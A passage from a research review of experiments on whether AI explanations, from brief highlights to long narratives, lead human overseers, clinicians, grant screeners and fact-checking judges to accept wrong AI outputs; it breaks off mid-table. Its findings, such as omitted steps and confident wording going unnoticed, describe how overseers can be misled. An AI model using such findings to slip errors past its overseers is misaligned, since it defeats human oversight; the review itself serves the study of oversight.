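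Two experiments measured behaviour. Chu's random saliency maps, in effect placebo explanations, did not measurably change how closely people followed the model. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports a pilot study on lending in which people followed 62.0 per cent of wrong recommendations without an explanation, 62.5 per cent with a list of important features, and 70.9 per cent with predicted outcomes as the explanation. If any explanation were enough to make people follow wrong recommendations more often, the list of features should have done so too. The pilot is only weak evidence because people varied widely within each group, but it suggests that content matters.

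### Steps that are no longer there

The paralegal's display left out the schedule that made the answer wrong. If brief explanations do harm by omitting such information, people should have trouble noticing that something is missing. *Critical or Compliant?* tested this with 800 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, each of whom saw one case.

Each case had an image, a short description of a social situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the conduct was morally acceptable. The researchers used 400 situations and prepared two verdicts for each, one that matched the label in a published benchmark and one that contradicted it. GPT-4V wrote the original reasoning, and GPT-5.2 and two human annotators checked it for errors. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and put one error into the rest:

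- **Omission:** they removed a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap.
- **Contradiction:** they rewrote a sentence so that it conflicted with an earlier one.
- **Hallucination:** they added a plausible detail that was not in the image or the description.

Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7. In the table, d′ measures how well people distinguished each kind of flawed reasoning from intact reasoning, calculated from the share who reported an error. The last column gives the share who missed the error and still rated their agreement or trust at 5 or more.

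| | Reported an error | d′ | Agreement | Trust | Missed error, high reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact reasoning | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 | 14.5% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 | 13.0% |

People were about half as sensitive to omissions as to the other errors. The 27.5 per cent figure is high because so many people missed the omissions, not because a missing step made them more trusting. Among those who missed the error, about 45 per cent relied heavily on the AI after an omission, 47 per cent after a contradiction and 39 per cent after a hallucination. The exact figure for omissions is uncertain because the paper's appendix gives 42 per cent for correct verdicts and 35 per cent for incorrect ones, which can't average to 27.5. Omissions are worst in both sets of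 figures.

Bansal and colleagues suggest one reason people don't question such gaps. They compare their participants, some of whom went with the AI whenever they were undecided, to people in conversation, who assume a speaker is truthful unless something arouses suspicion. An omission is less likely to arouse suspicion than a contradiction because it gives the reader no statement to object to.

The wording of the question may also have made omissions harder to report. A person asked whether the reasoning contains an error might reasonably answer no if every sentence in it is true. When the researchers asked an AI checker a similar general question, it found 31 per cent of omissions. Giving it definitions of the three error types raised this to 79 per cent, with no more false alarms. People might also improve if they knew to look for missing steps, but the researchers did not test this.

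The experiment supports only the first half of the prediction. Participants missed omissions more often than other errors, but the researchers varied the verdict separately, so the missing sentence was not what made a verdict wrong. Removing one sentence also tests the effect of a gap in the argument rather than of a shorter text overall. Palod's comparison of summaries with full traces is the closest test of the second half, and the summaries did no measurable harm there. The moral setting matters too, because people could reach their own verdict. When the AI's verdict contradicted the benchmark, 27 per cent of people reported an error in intact reasoning, compared with 4 per cent when it matched. They seem to have judged the reasoning partly by whether they liked the conclusion.

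*Critical or Compliant?* also varied the tone of the reasoning while keeping its length about the same. People reported errors in 50.4 per cent of cases with hedged wording and 40.5 per cent with confident wording, while their agreement and trust hardly changed. These rates combine flawed and intact reasoning, so confident wording may have made people less willing to report errors whether or not the reasoning was flawed. Shortening a rationale can also make it sound more confident, because editors often cut "possibly" and "it seems" first.

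### A model of when people check

A short explanation might also raise scrutiny, by making it quicker to check the answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people overrely on AI when checking seems to cost more than it is worth. Their model has four steps:

1. A person can accept the AI's answer, which takes almost no effort, or engage with the task by solving it alone or checking the answer.
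2. Each option has benefits, such as a better chance of being right, and costs, such as time and mental effort.
3. The person weighs these, often without being aware of it, and takes the option that seems better.
4. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking enough cheaper to change that choice.

The researchers state this in words, but a simple version in symbols shows what follows from it. Let q be the chance that the AI is right, p the chance that the person is right after checking, B the reward for a right answer and C the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

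(p − q)B > C.

Suppose the AI is right 80 per cent of the time and checking always reveals the right answer. If a right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If it earns one cent, checking is worth up to a fifth of a cent. An explanation changes whether people check only if it reduces the effort of checking from above that limit to below it. People will check an easy task with or without an explanation, and they won't check a hard one if the explanation is unhelpful.

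The model also predicts that people will check less as AI improves. With an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time, checking for the same 50-cent reward is worth only half a cent on average. If the AI is more accurate than the person would be even after checking, the model implies that the person will never check. That is sensible for someone who only wants as many right answers as possible, but it defeats the purpose of an overseer whose job is to catch rare errors.

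### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the model on 731 people recruited online. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. In some conditions it also showed its path to that exit, and whenever the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall. Participants practised with feedback and then worked without it.

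The table gives the main comparisons. The estimates are on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, not in percentage points, and a positive number means the change reduced overreliance.

| Change | Maze | Estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: adding a drawn path to the answer | Easy, 10 × 10 | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| | Medium, 25 × 25 | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| | Hard, 50 × 50 | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
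| Study 2: drawing the path instead of writing it out | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Study 4: paying 50 cents per right answer instead of 1 cent | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |
| Study 4: adding a drawn path to the answer | Hard | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) |

In the first study, with 340 people, those who saw only the AI's answer accepted more wrong exits in medium mazes than in easy ones. Adding the drawn path clearly helped only in the hard mazes. The researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones too, and the interval there does not rule out a modest benefit. They had also expected the benefit in hard mazes to depend on how much people enjoy demanding thought, but found no sign that it did.

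The second study added 170 people who saw the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"). The list gave the same route as the drawing but took more effort to follow, and people who read it overrelied about as much as people with no explanation. This result counts against the idea that easy reading makes people credulous, since the drawing was easier to read and led people to accept fewer wrong answers. In mazes, though, the drawing is also easier to check, whereas a smoothly written rationale can be easy to read but hard to check.

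In the third study, 31 more people saw hard mazes with displays that made the AI's mistakes more obvious. For 16 of them, the path stopped where it would have crossed a wall, and for the other 15 it turned blue from that point on. Nobody in the blue-path group accepted a wrong exit, but the group saw only about 45 of them in total. The display also needs software that can detect the error, and such software could simply reject the answer.

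In the fourth study, with 114 people, overreliance fell when the pay for a right answer was raised. In the fifth, 76 people chose between a bare answer for 100 credits and an explained answer for fewer, with the price of the explanation adjusted after each choice. They gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for a written one. A hundred credits was worth at most ten cents, so both differences were under two cents.

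Together, the studies give good evidence that effort and reward affect overreliance. They give only indirect evidence about checking, because the researchers measured whether people accepted the AI's answer, not whether they traced the path.

### Why most rationales are harder to check than a path

A reader can check a drawn path by seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, because nothing elsewhere in the maze can make such a path invalid. The paralegal's three highlighted phrases were not enough on their own, because a schedule near the end of the lease could overturn them. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that the highlights in most AI systems give incomplete information about why the model answered as it did.

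In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) generalize this difference, arguing that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They compare such explanations to the solution of a puzzle that is slow to solve but quick to check. On their account, it hardly matters for a single decision whether the explanation shows how the AI reached its answer.

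They support the claim with 29 results from earlier experiments, checking in each case whether people with AI did better than people or AI alone. People with AI did better in all five cases where the explanation allowed verification. They did better in only three of the 24 cases where it didn't, and in those three they also did better without the explanation.

Highlighting part of a source is sometimes enough to let a reader check an AI's answer, and sometimes not. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that says so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. But if it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise at the start, the reader can't tell from the highlights that the review ends by calling the film terrible.

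The argument has some weaknesses. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, in experiments whose results were already known. They judged that Bansal's arguments for LSAT questions did not, yet a language model's explanations greatly improved accuracy on such questions in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Even if these explanations did allow verification, the theory is only useful if we can tell that before seeing the results. The test is also demanding, because an explanation could lower the false acceptance rate without making people and AI together better than either alone.

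Fok and Weld acknowledge other limits. Verification is a matter of degree, and it can be one-sided. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, the exit may still be reachable, so the person still has to solve the maze. A right answer may come with an obviously bad reason, and the reader may then reject the answer or have to start again. And nobody can verify a prediction that a defendant will reoffend by reading their file, because the outcome also depends on things that haven't happened yet.

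The reader also needs some knowledge to check the explanation against. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses decision theory to show that an explanation can help without adding information, by making a conclusion easier to reach. But someone who knows nothing about how the facts or the AI's predictions relate to the right answer can't judge either the prediction or the reason given for it. To help that person, the explanation would have to state the missing information, such as the probability that the AI is right.

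### People who choose not to look

The cost-benefit model assumes that people recognise when an explanation is worth having. A lending experiment by the economist Alex Chan, reported in *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), suggests that they often don't. Participants acted as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans for two unemployed borrowers, one rated low-risk by an AI and the other high-risk. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80 per cent chose to see the ratings, but only about 45 per cent the reasons for them.

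Some participants probably skipped the explanation to avoid an uncomfortable discovery, not just to save effort. In a version that drew attention to fairness, participants who earned more if the borrowers repaid were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip it than participants with no stake in repayment. The gap almost vanished when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail (whether a phone number was odd or even, in the experiment's 2025 registered plan), even though the explanation took about as much effort to read. People were more likely to overrule the AI's profitable recommendation when explanations revealed that it penalised non-white or female borrowers.

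A second experiment removed the conflict between profit and fairness, and people still undervalued explanations. Participants considered a loan that an AI had labelled high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years, and said how much they would pay to learn whether that was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because if unemployment had caused the label, the label was probably mistaken. Yet their offers fell by 25.6 per cent. Offers rose only when the experimenter took participants through the logic, in which case they increased by 23.7 per cent.

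Chan did not vary the length of explanations or measure how often people accepted wrong outputs. The results are still relevant to brevity because a short display often puts the full reasoning one click away, where it helps only the people who click.

### Which predictions survive

| Mechanism | What experiments have measured | What remains inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Checking becomes cheap | Easier explanations and higher pay reduced overreliance in mazes | That people checked more, and that written rationales work the same way |
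| Missing steps hide errors | People noticed omissions less often than other errors | That this makes them accept more wrong answers |
| Length looks like competence | Longer explanations raised confidence | That length did this, and not the extra content |
| Any reason will do | Empty reasons raised stated trust in some studies and not in others | That they make people accept more wrong answers |
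| Easy reading feels like truth | The easier format reduced overreliance in mazes, against the prediction | Whether fluent prose has the opposite effect |

The idea that people check more when checking is easier has the best support, but it seems to conflict with Nguyen's experiment. Highlights saved students time there, yet led them to accept more wrong answers. The conflict goes away if the highlights made only part of the check easier. Students could quickly confirm that the coloured numbers matched the question, and may have stopped there. In the model, highlights lower C, the effort of checking, but they also lower p, the chance of being right afterwards, and a reader may notice only the first change. If so, highlights should help people catch errors in the marked text and make them miss errors elsewhere. The students' results fit this account but don't test it, because the experiment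 did not compare errors in marked and unmarked text.

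## Are experts less easily misled than novices?

An expert can usually check an AI's answer with less effort than a novice, and is more likely to be right after checking. The cost-benefit model of Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore predicts that experts will check more often. A property lawyer given the paralegal's lease would probably look for conditions about unpaid rent whether or not the display marked any. Most of the experiments so far used crowd workers or students, so trained overseers may accept wrong outputs less often than the results suggest.

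The evidence only partly supports the idea that experts are less easily misled than novices. People who know a subject are harder to mislead when an explanation contradicts something they can see for themselves. But doctors often follow wrong AI advice, with or without an explanation. In a large field experiment, a written rationale swayed experienced screeners about as much as students.

### When the expert can see the mistake

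Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 136 people with varying knowledge of birds to identify species with an AI's help. Some of the AI's explanations were wrong, and some were worded more assertively than others. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), the wrong explanations did not match the picture, and they lowered accuracy most among non-experts. Someone who knows the species can check the explanation against the bird, while a novice may not know which features matter. The 2024 study's main findings concern the explanation's correctness and the reader's expertise, not tone, so it is weak evidence on whether confident wording misleads novices more than experts.

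Experts and novices may also differ in other ways, such as how much they care about the task, which can skew a comparison between them. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) varied the material instead. Their 96 participants saw a classifier's readings of handwritten digits, either familiar ones or ones from Kannada, a script from southern India. The explanations were examples of similar digits. Familiarity affected how long people spent on right and wrong classifications, and how correct and helpful they thought them. This suggests that knowledge of the material affects how people use an explanation, but the study mostly measured opinions, not decisions to accept or reject classifications.

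### Skin conditions, lay people and doctors

A 2026 paper in Nature Medicine tested explanations written by a language model on lay people and doctors. TechFeed, a technology news site, describes two experiments. In one, 623 lay people judged whether pictures of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. In the other, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students chose between four conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma. Each participant saw the AI's prediction in one of four formats. The simplest had only the prediction and a confidence score, and others added a heat map, example images or a written explanation.

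DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives these changes in accuracy:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people, AI wrong | −14.6% | −21.1% |
| Lay people, AI right | a smaller gain | +13.4% |
| Physicians, overall | +25.8% | +17.7% |

Lay people had only two options, so a fall in their accuracy when the AI was wrong means they accepted more wrong answers. If the figures are percentage points, the written explanation raised their acceptance of wrong answers by 6.5 points, close to the average of 6.7 in Kim's experiment. Explanations also often made people more confident in a wrong answer.

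In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lay participants found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. This matters for sparse explanations because, when they are vague, they give the reader few specific claims to compare with the image. A reader can disprove "irregular border at the upper left" more easily than "concerning features".

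Accounts of the physicians' results differ slightly. MIT IMES reports that wrong AI assistance did not mislead them, while Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* says that the persuasive effect fades "sharply, though not completely" with training. MIT also reports that physicians did best with the prediction alone, but the gap between 25.8 and 17.7 per cent was not statistically significant, and each of the four formats had only about 38 of the 153 physicians. When physicians read an explanation, their confidence did better match whether they were right, which could help an overseer decide which cases to pass to a colleague.

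This is the most direct evidence that training protects people from persuasive text, but the two groups did different tasks. A novice can easily imagine a melanoma where the text describes one, whereas the physicians had to tell apart four conditions and knew something about all of them. To separate the effect of training from that of the task, researchers would have to give lay people and physicians the same pictures.

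### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Other clinical studies are less encouraging about trained overseers. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease. Some of the AI predictions came from a sound model and others from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased version, for example, tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw an explanation, an image marking the regions that had influenced the prediction.

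Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. Adding the reported changes to that baseline gives:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and marked image |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points, roughly four times as much as the sound ones raised it. The researchers hoped that the marked images would expose the bias, because they highlighted parts of the X-ray with little bearing on the diagnosis. The images recovered 2.3 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may not have helped at all. The interval also makes much harm unlikely. If highlights had lowered these clinicians' accuracy as much as they lowered the students' in Nguyen's experiment, the study would probably have detected the drop.

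*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two explanation formats with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest X-rays and then saw advice from a simulated AI. One group saw the relevant region of the X-ray marked, and the other saw the X-ray compared with example images from earlier cases.

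| | Region marked | Comparison with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians right when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians right when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Marking the region helped considerably when the advice was right, and the small loss when it was wrong could be due to chance. Physicians were also quicker to agree with the AI when it marked a region, whether or not the advice was right. This held for both radiologists and non-radiologists. However, the format and the AI's stated confidence together affected the two groups' accuracy differently.

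Physicians were wrong about three quarters of the time when the AI was wrong, which is alarming, but the study had no group without AI and no group that saw the advice without an explanation. It can therefore show which of the two formats is more persuasive, but not how much of the error was due to overreliance.

The clinical result most relevant to the worry about crisp explanations comes from psychiatry. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for fictional patients and scored the choices against a consensus of specialists in psychiatric drugs. Machine-learning recommendations did not significantly improve the choices overall. When a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation that gave little information, the choices were significantly worse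 than unaided ones.

That result does not by itself show that brief, clear explanations mislead professionals more than fuller ones, because it compares each format with unaided choices, not with the other formats. A significant drop with one format and a non-significant drop with another can occur even when the two formats have nearly the same effect. The easily understood format also differed from the others in content, so brevity may not have been responsible.

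A more recent trial by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that a fuller explanation from a language model helped specialists. In a 2025 preprint of the work, radiologists made 2,020 assessments of patient cases. They were 12.2 per cent more accurate with a diagnosis and step-by-step reasoning than without AI, and 7.2 per cent more accurate than with the diagnosis alone (p = 0.04). A list of several possible diagnoses helped less than the step-by-step reasoning. These are overall figures, so part of the gain may come from radiologists agreeing more often with correct diagnoses. Still, Palod's participants, who had only finished high school, gained less clearly from a full reasoning trace, and radiologists are better placed to notice a bad step.

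### Screening proposals for a prize

In all these studies, a diagnosis or species is either right or wrong. Many overseers make less clear-cut judgements, such as whether an idea deserves funding, where experts have no fact to check the AI against. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) tested such judgements with MIT Solve, a programme that funds start-ups with social aims. MIT Solve receives thousands of applications a year, and screeners reject about half before outside judges see them.

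The researchers picked 48 of the 531 proposals submitted to a 2024 competition on health equity. The 228 screeners included 72 experts (20 MIT Solve staff and 52 reviewers and others connected with the programme). The other 156, whom the researchers call community screeners, were 113 business undergraduates and 43 students or recent graduates from a leadership programme. The two groups made 3,002 decisions in total.

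GPT-4 judged each proposal on five criteria. Three were largely factual: whether the proposal had reached the prototype stage, addressed the question set and used technology. The other two depended more on opinion: whether the application was complete and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. Each screener worked in two of three conditions:

- the proposal with no AI verdict
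- the proposal and GPT-4's verdict on each criterion
- the proposal, the verdicts and a written rationale of about 200 words for each criterion

The researchers call this rationale a narrative. In an interview for ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, one of them stressed that it is only a reason given for a yes or a no, not really the AI explaining itself.

The table gives the share of decisions that matched GPT-4's verdict, partly calculated from the effects that Lane and colleagues report. The condition without AI shows how often people would have agreed with GPT-4 anyway.

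| GPT-4's verdict | No AI shown | Verdict only | Verdict and narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on factual grounds | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on grounds of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All verdicts | 54% | 73% | 75% |

The verdict alone raised agreement from 54 to 73 per cent. The narrative added only 2 points overall, but about 12 points when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on grounds of opinion (p = 0.006). It made no detectable difference to agreement with factual rejections. A screener can look up whether a prototype exists but not whether a proposal is "good enough", so a fluent argument may have more influence on matters of opinion.

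Experts did not differ significantly from non-experts in how much the verdicts or narratives affected them, with one exception. When GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal, the narrative raised agreement mainly among non-experts. Experts thus seemed to resist GPT-4's arguments only when those arguments favoured a proposal. With only 72 experts, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

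The time limit may have prevented experts from using what they knew. Each screener had two and a half minutes per proposal. The five 200-word narratives came to about 1,000 words, and a person reading 250 words a minute would get through little more than 600 in that time, even without opening the proposal. The narratives were therefore not crisp, and screeners may have taken them as a sign that reasons existed, much as Eiband's participants took the app's promise.

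### Did the narratives improve decisions?

Following GPT-4 more often was a mistake only if its verdicts were worse than the screeners' own. The researchers have changed their conclusions on this point between versions of the paper.

The 2024 draft mentions quality only in a supplementary analysis based on ratings by outside judges. Screeners who saw only the verdict chose better proposals than screeners without AI or those given narratives. The draft otherwise presents narratives fairly favorably. It reports that screeners who clicked more while reading a proposal were more likely to overrule a factual rejection when they had a narrative, and it interprets this as a sign of scrutiny. But screeners who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have clicked more to find support for their view.

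Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) dropped the word "advantage" from the paper's title, renaming it *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. They report that screeners did better in both AI conditions than without AI, and that adding narratives brought no improvement over the AI's verdict alone. They add that narratives may have led screeners to reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

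The 2026 version is more critical of narratives, concluding that verdicts alone improved decisions but verdicts with narratives did not (Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). Narratives made people especially likely to follow the AI's rejections, "substantially increasing false negatives", meaning good proposals that screeners rejected. The researchers now argue that narratives suppress "productive overrides", where a person correctly overrules the AI, because persuasive text replaces independent checking. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* adds that four human experts determined which decisions counted as correct.

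In all three versions, screeners who saw narratives did no better than screeners who saw only the AI's verdict. The versions differ on whether screeners with narratives did better than screeners without AI, possibly in part because the standard for a correct decision changed from outside judges' ratings to the opinion of a panel of four experts.

Wright gives no figure for the extra wrong rejections, but the agreement rates suggest a rough limit. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal, about 60 per cent of screeners who saw only the verdict did so, compared with about 65 per cent of those who also saw a narrative. That is about 5 more rejections per 100 such decisions. Some of those proposals presumably deserved rejection, so the increase in wrong rejections would be smaller, unless narratives also made screeners keep more weak proposals. The researchers also set a strict standard for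 GPT-4's recommendations, because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the proposals. A proposal passed only if it scored at least 75 per cent on every criterion, and 20 of the 48 (42 per cent) did. Screeners without AI passed 68 per cent.

Two thirds of the screeners were students or recent graduates, though Wright and Okoone both describe all 228 as experienced. The overall results are therefore weaker evidence about professionals than they suggest. The evidence on expertise is the comparison between the two groups, which comes from the 2024 draft.

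### What expertise changes

Expertise probably reduces false acceptance when overseers can reach their own answer from the evidence and have time to do so. The bird and skin-condition tasks fit that description, though only the bird study compared experts and novices on the same task. Expertise seems to help much less when the decision is a matter of opinion, as at MIT Solve. A professional also isn't necessarily an expert on the case at hand. Jabbour's clinicians treated patients with respiratory failure but did not specialize in reading X-rays, and the clinicians in Bussone's small study were also working outside their specialty.

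There is less reason to think that expertise changes which formats mislead people. Radiologists and other physicians were both quicker to trust a marked region than a set of examples, and experts and students at MIT Solve both followed narratives more when judging matters of opinion. The skin study suggests that a written explanation adds to lay people's errors but not noticeably to physicians', which would mean that the format's effect depends on expertise. Testing that properly would take more physicians, with lay people judging the same cases.

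## Which kinds of AI help make human judges more accurate?

AI companies rely on human verdicts to train their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the model produce more outputs like those rated highly. If the judges accept wrong answers that look right, the model learns to produce more of them. Companies also need human verdicts to measure how good a model is. Companies that replace human judges with AI raters still need people to train and test the raters. As models take on harder tasks, fewer people can check the outputs alone, so researchers in scalable oversight give judges AI help, though that help can also mislead them.

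### Evidence, reasoning and verdicts in fact-checking

The closest test of explanation formats in oversight comes from Google DeepMind. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked people recruited online to judge whether individual sentences from the Gemini chatbot's answers were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers given in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the right answer.

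The researchers also built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which worked in five steps:

1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for evidence on each claim.
3. It picked out the most relevant quotations, copied word for word from the search results.
4. It explained what the evidence showed about each claim.
5. It gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

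They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of usable runs that gave this verdict.

The AI was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences, and people working alone were right on 75.1 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, the AI was right on 60.5 per cent and the majority vote of several people was right on 71.3 per cent. Leaving those 280 to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. The experiment on formats concentrated on these low-confidence sentences, where people could help most and the AI's reasoning was most likely to be wrong.

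Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, rated the sentences. One group had no help, another saw only the AI's search results, and a third saw the search results and the selected quotations (evidence-only assistance). Six groups saw different combinations of evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. The last group saw two full outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The interface repeatedly displayed warnings that the help could be misleading.

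| What judges saw | Judges right when the AI was right | Judges right when the AI was wrong | Judges right overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 0.85 | −0.13 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 0.95 | −0.60 |

The 45 per cent follows from the other figures. The AI was right on 60.5 per cent of these sentences, so if x is the judges' accuracy on the rest,

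0.605 × 86 + 0.395x = 69.8,

which makes x about 45. To calculate d′ and c, the table treats agreement with the AI's verdict as acceptance, even for judges who never saw that verdict.

Evidence-only assistance helped judges when the AI was right (p = 0.009) and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the AI was right, but judges then accepted more than half of the AI's errors, compared with about 38 per cent for judges who worked alone. The evidence mainly improved judges' ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, whereas adding reasoning and verdicts mainly made them more inclined to agree with the AI. Kim and colleagues found a similar difference between sources and explanations.

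### Length or content?

Showing judges only a verdict and a confidence score, which is about as terse as AI help can be, also caused overreliance (p = 0.042). In the researchers' statistical model, it lowered accuracy on the AI's errors from 61.5 per cent to roughly 53 per cent. The confidence score on these sentences was never above 62 per cent, and the display described such scores as low, yet judges apparently still took the verdict as a reason to agree.

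A bare verdict did not cause significant overreliance, but that doesn't show it was safer than a verdict with a confidence score. When the AI was wrong, the verdict with a score had an effect of −0.356 on accuracy, on the model's scale. The bare verdict and the formats that gave reasoning without a verdict had effects between −0.343 and −0.172. None of these was statistically significant, but at least one was almost as harmful as the verdict with a score and just missed significance (p = 0.054).

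Length does not explain these results. A verdict with a confidence score, one of the shortest formats, led judges to follow the AI's errors, and so did the full output, one of the longest. Several quotations of a couple of sentences each did not have this effect. The longest format, with two opposing outputs, neither helped nor harmed. Both harmful formats gave the judge the AI's conclusion along with support for it, either reasoning or a confidence score. Jain and colleagues didn't vary length while keeping the content the same, so a shorter version of the full output might have done more or less harm.

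The evidence for overreliance is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. Showing judges the AI's full output lowered their accuracy when the AI was wrong (p < 0.001). Showing only quotations raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023), but this gain would not be significant after a strict correction for comparing nine kinds of help with none. The results are also consistent with quotations lowering accuracy by a few points when the AI is wrong.

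Evidence takes time to read, and judges were slower with every kind of help than they were alone. They were slowest with search results by themselves. The AI also chose which quotations to show, so it could have left out the decisive one. For example, quoting clause 14 of the lease without the schedule would have helped the paralegal no more than the highlights did.

### Paying judges to be careful

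Vasconcelos and colleagues found that higher pay reduced overreliance in maze tasks, so Jain and colleagues tried a bonus. Judges who rated at least six sentences and got at least 80 per cent of their ratings right earned double their hourly pay.

The bonus raised unaided judges' accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong from 61.4 to 67.1 per cent (p = 0.049). Even with the bonus, judges who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were far less accurate on those sentences than unaided judges who had the same bonus (p < 0.001). Their accuracy was roughly 40 per cent, based on the researchers' model.

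The results may differ because a factual claim is harder to check than a path through a maze. Someone checking a claim online may find conflicting sources and still be unsure, so extra effort helps them less. The comparison is also imperfect because the judges who had both help and a bonus did the task a week later than the unaided judges.

### When judges get better at the task

In a later wave, Jain and colleagues drew on the same pool of people, many of whom had done more fact-checking by then. Working alone, they were right on 74.1 per cent of the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3 per cent. Evidence-only assistance no longer measurably changed their accuracy. The full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, lowered it to 70.0 per cent (p = 0.004).

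Part of the explanation is that better judges lose more accuracy when they replace their own verdicts with the AI's. The AI was right on 60.5 per cent of these sentences, so a judge who is right 67.3 per cent of the time loses about 7 points of accuracy on average by swapping a typical verdict for the AI's. A judge who is right 74.1 per cent of the time loses about 14 points. Practised judges may also have already been finding the quoted evidence themselves, since they were about as accurate alone as the earlier group was with quotations.

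The result shows that help can stop working for a group of judges, but not that practice was the cause, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to practise. Weaker judges may have dropped out, and some judges had worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks in the meantime.

Practice, and not just the quotations, may also explain part of the improvement in the study's best overall result. After the main experiment, the researchers collected more ratings with evidence-only assistance and took the majority vote on each low-confidence sentence. Combined with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences, these votes were 91.3 per cent accurate, compared with 89.3 per cent using the original unaided judges. But people who had taken part before could take part again, and in the later wave, practised judges without any help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3 per cent.

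In another experiment, on reading comprehension, judges learned after each question whether they had been right. Their accuracy rose with practice, by about four points between their first ten questions and their last ten. The rise was similar with and without written arguments, so these judges didn't become noticeably better at using the arguments.

### Two possible answers instead of one

An interface might avoid pushing judges towards one conclusion by showing them two. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using questions from eight benchmarks that covered specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and signs of deception by an AI assistant. They selected the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and analysed 122 of them. Forty-six people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, and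 then gave their own answers.

| | No help | Two answers with explanations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges right when the AI was right | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points (p = 0.006) |
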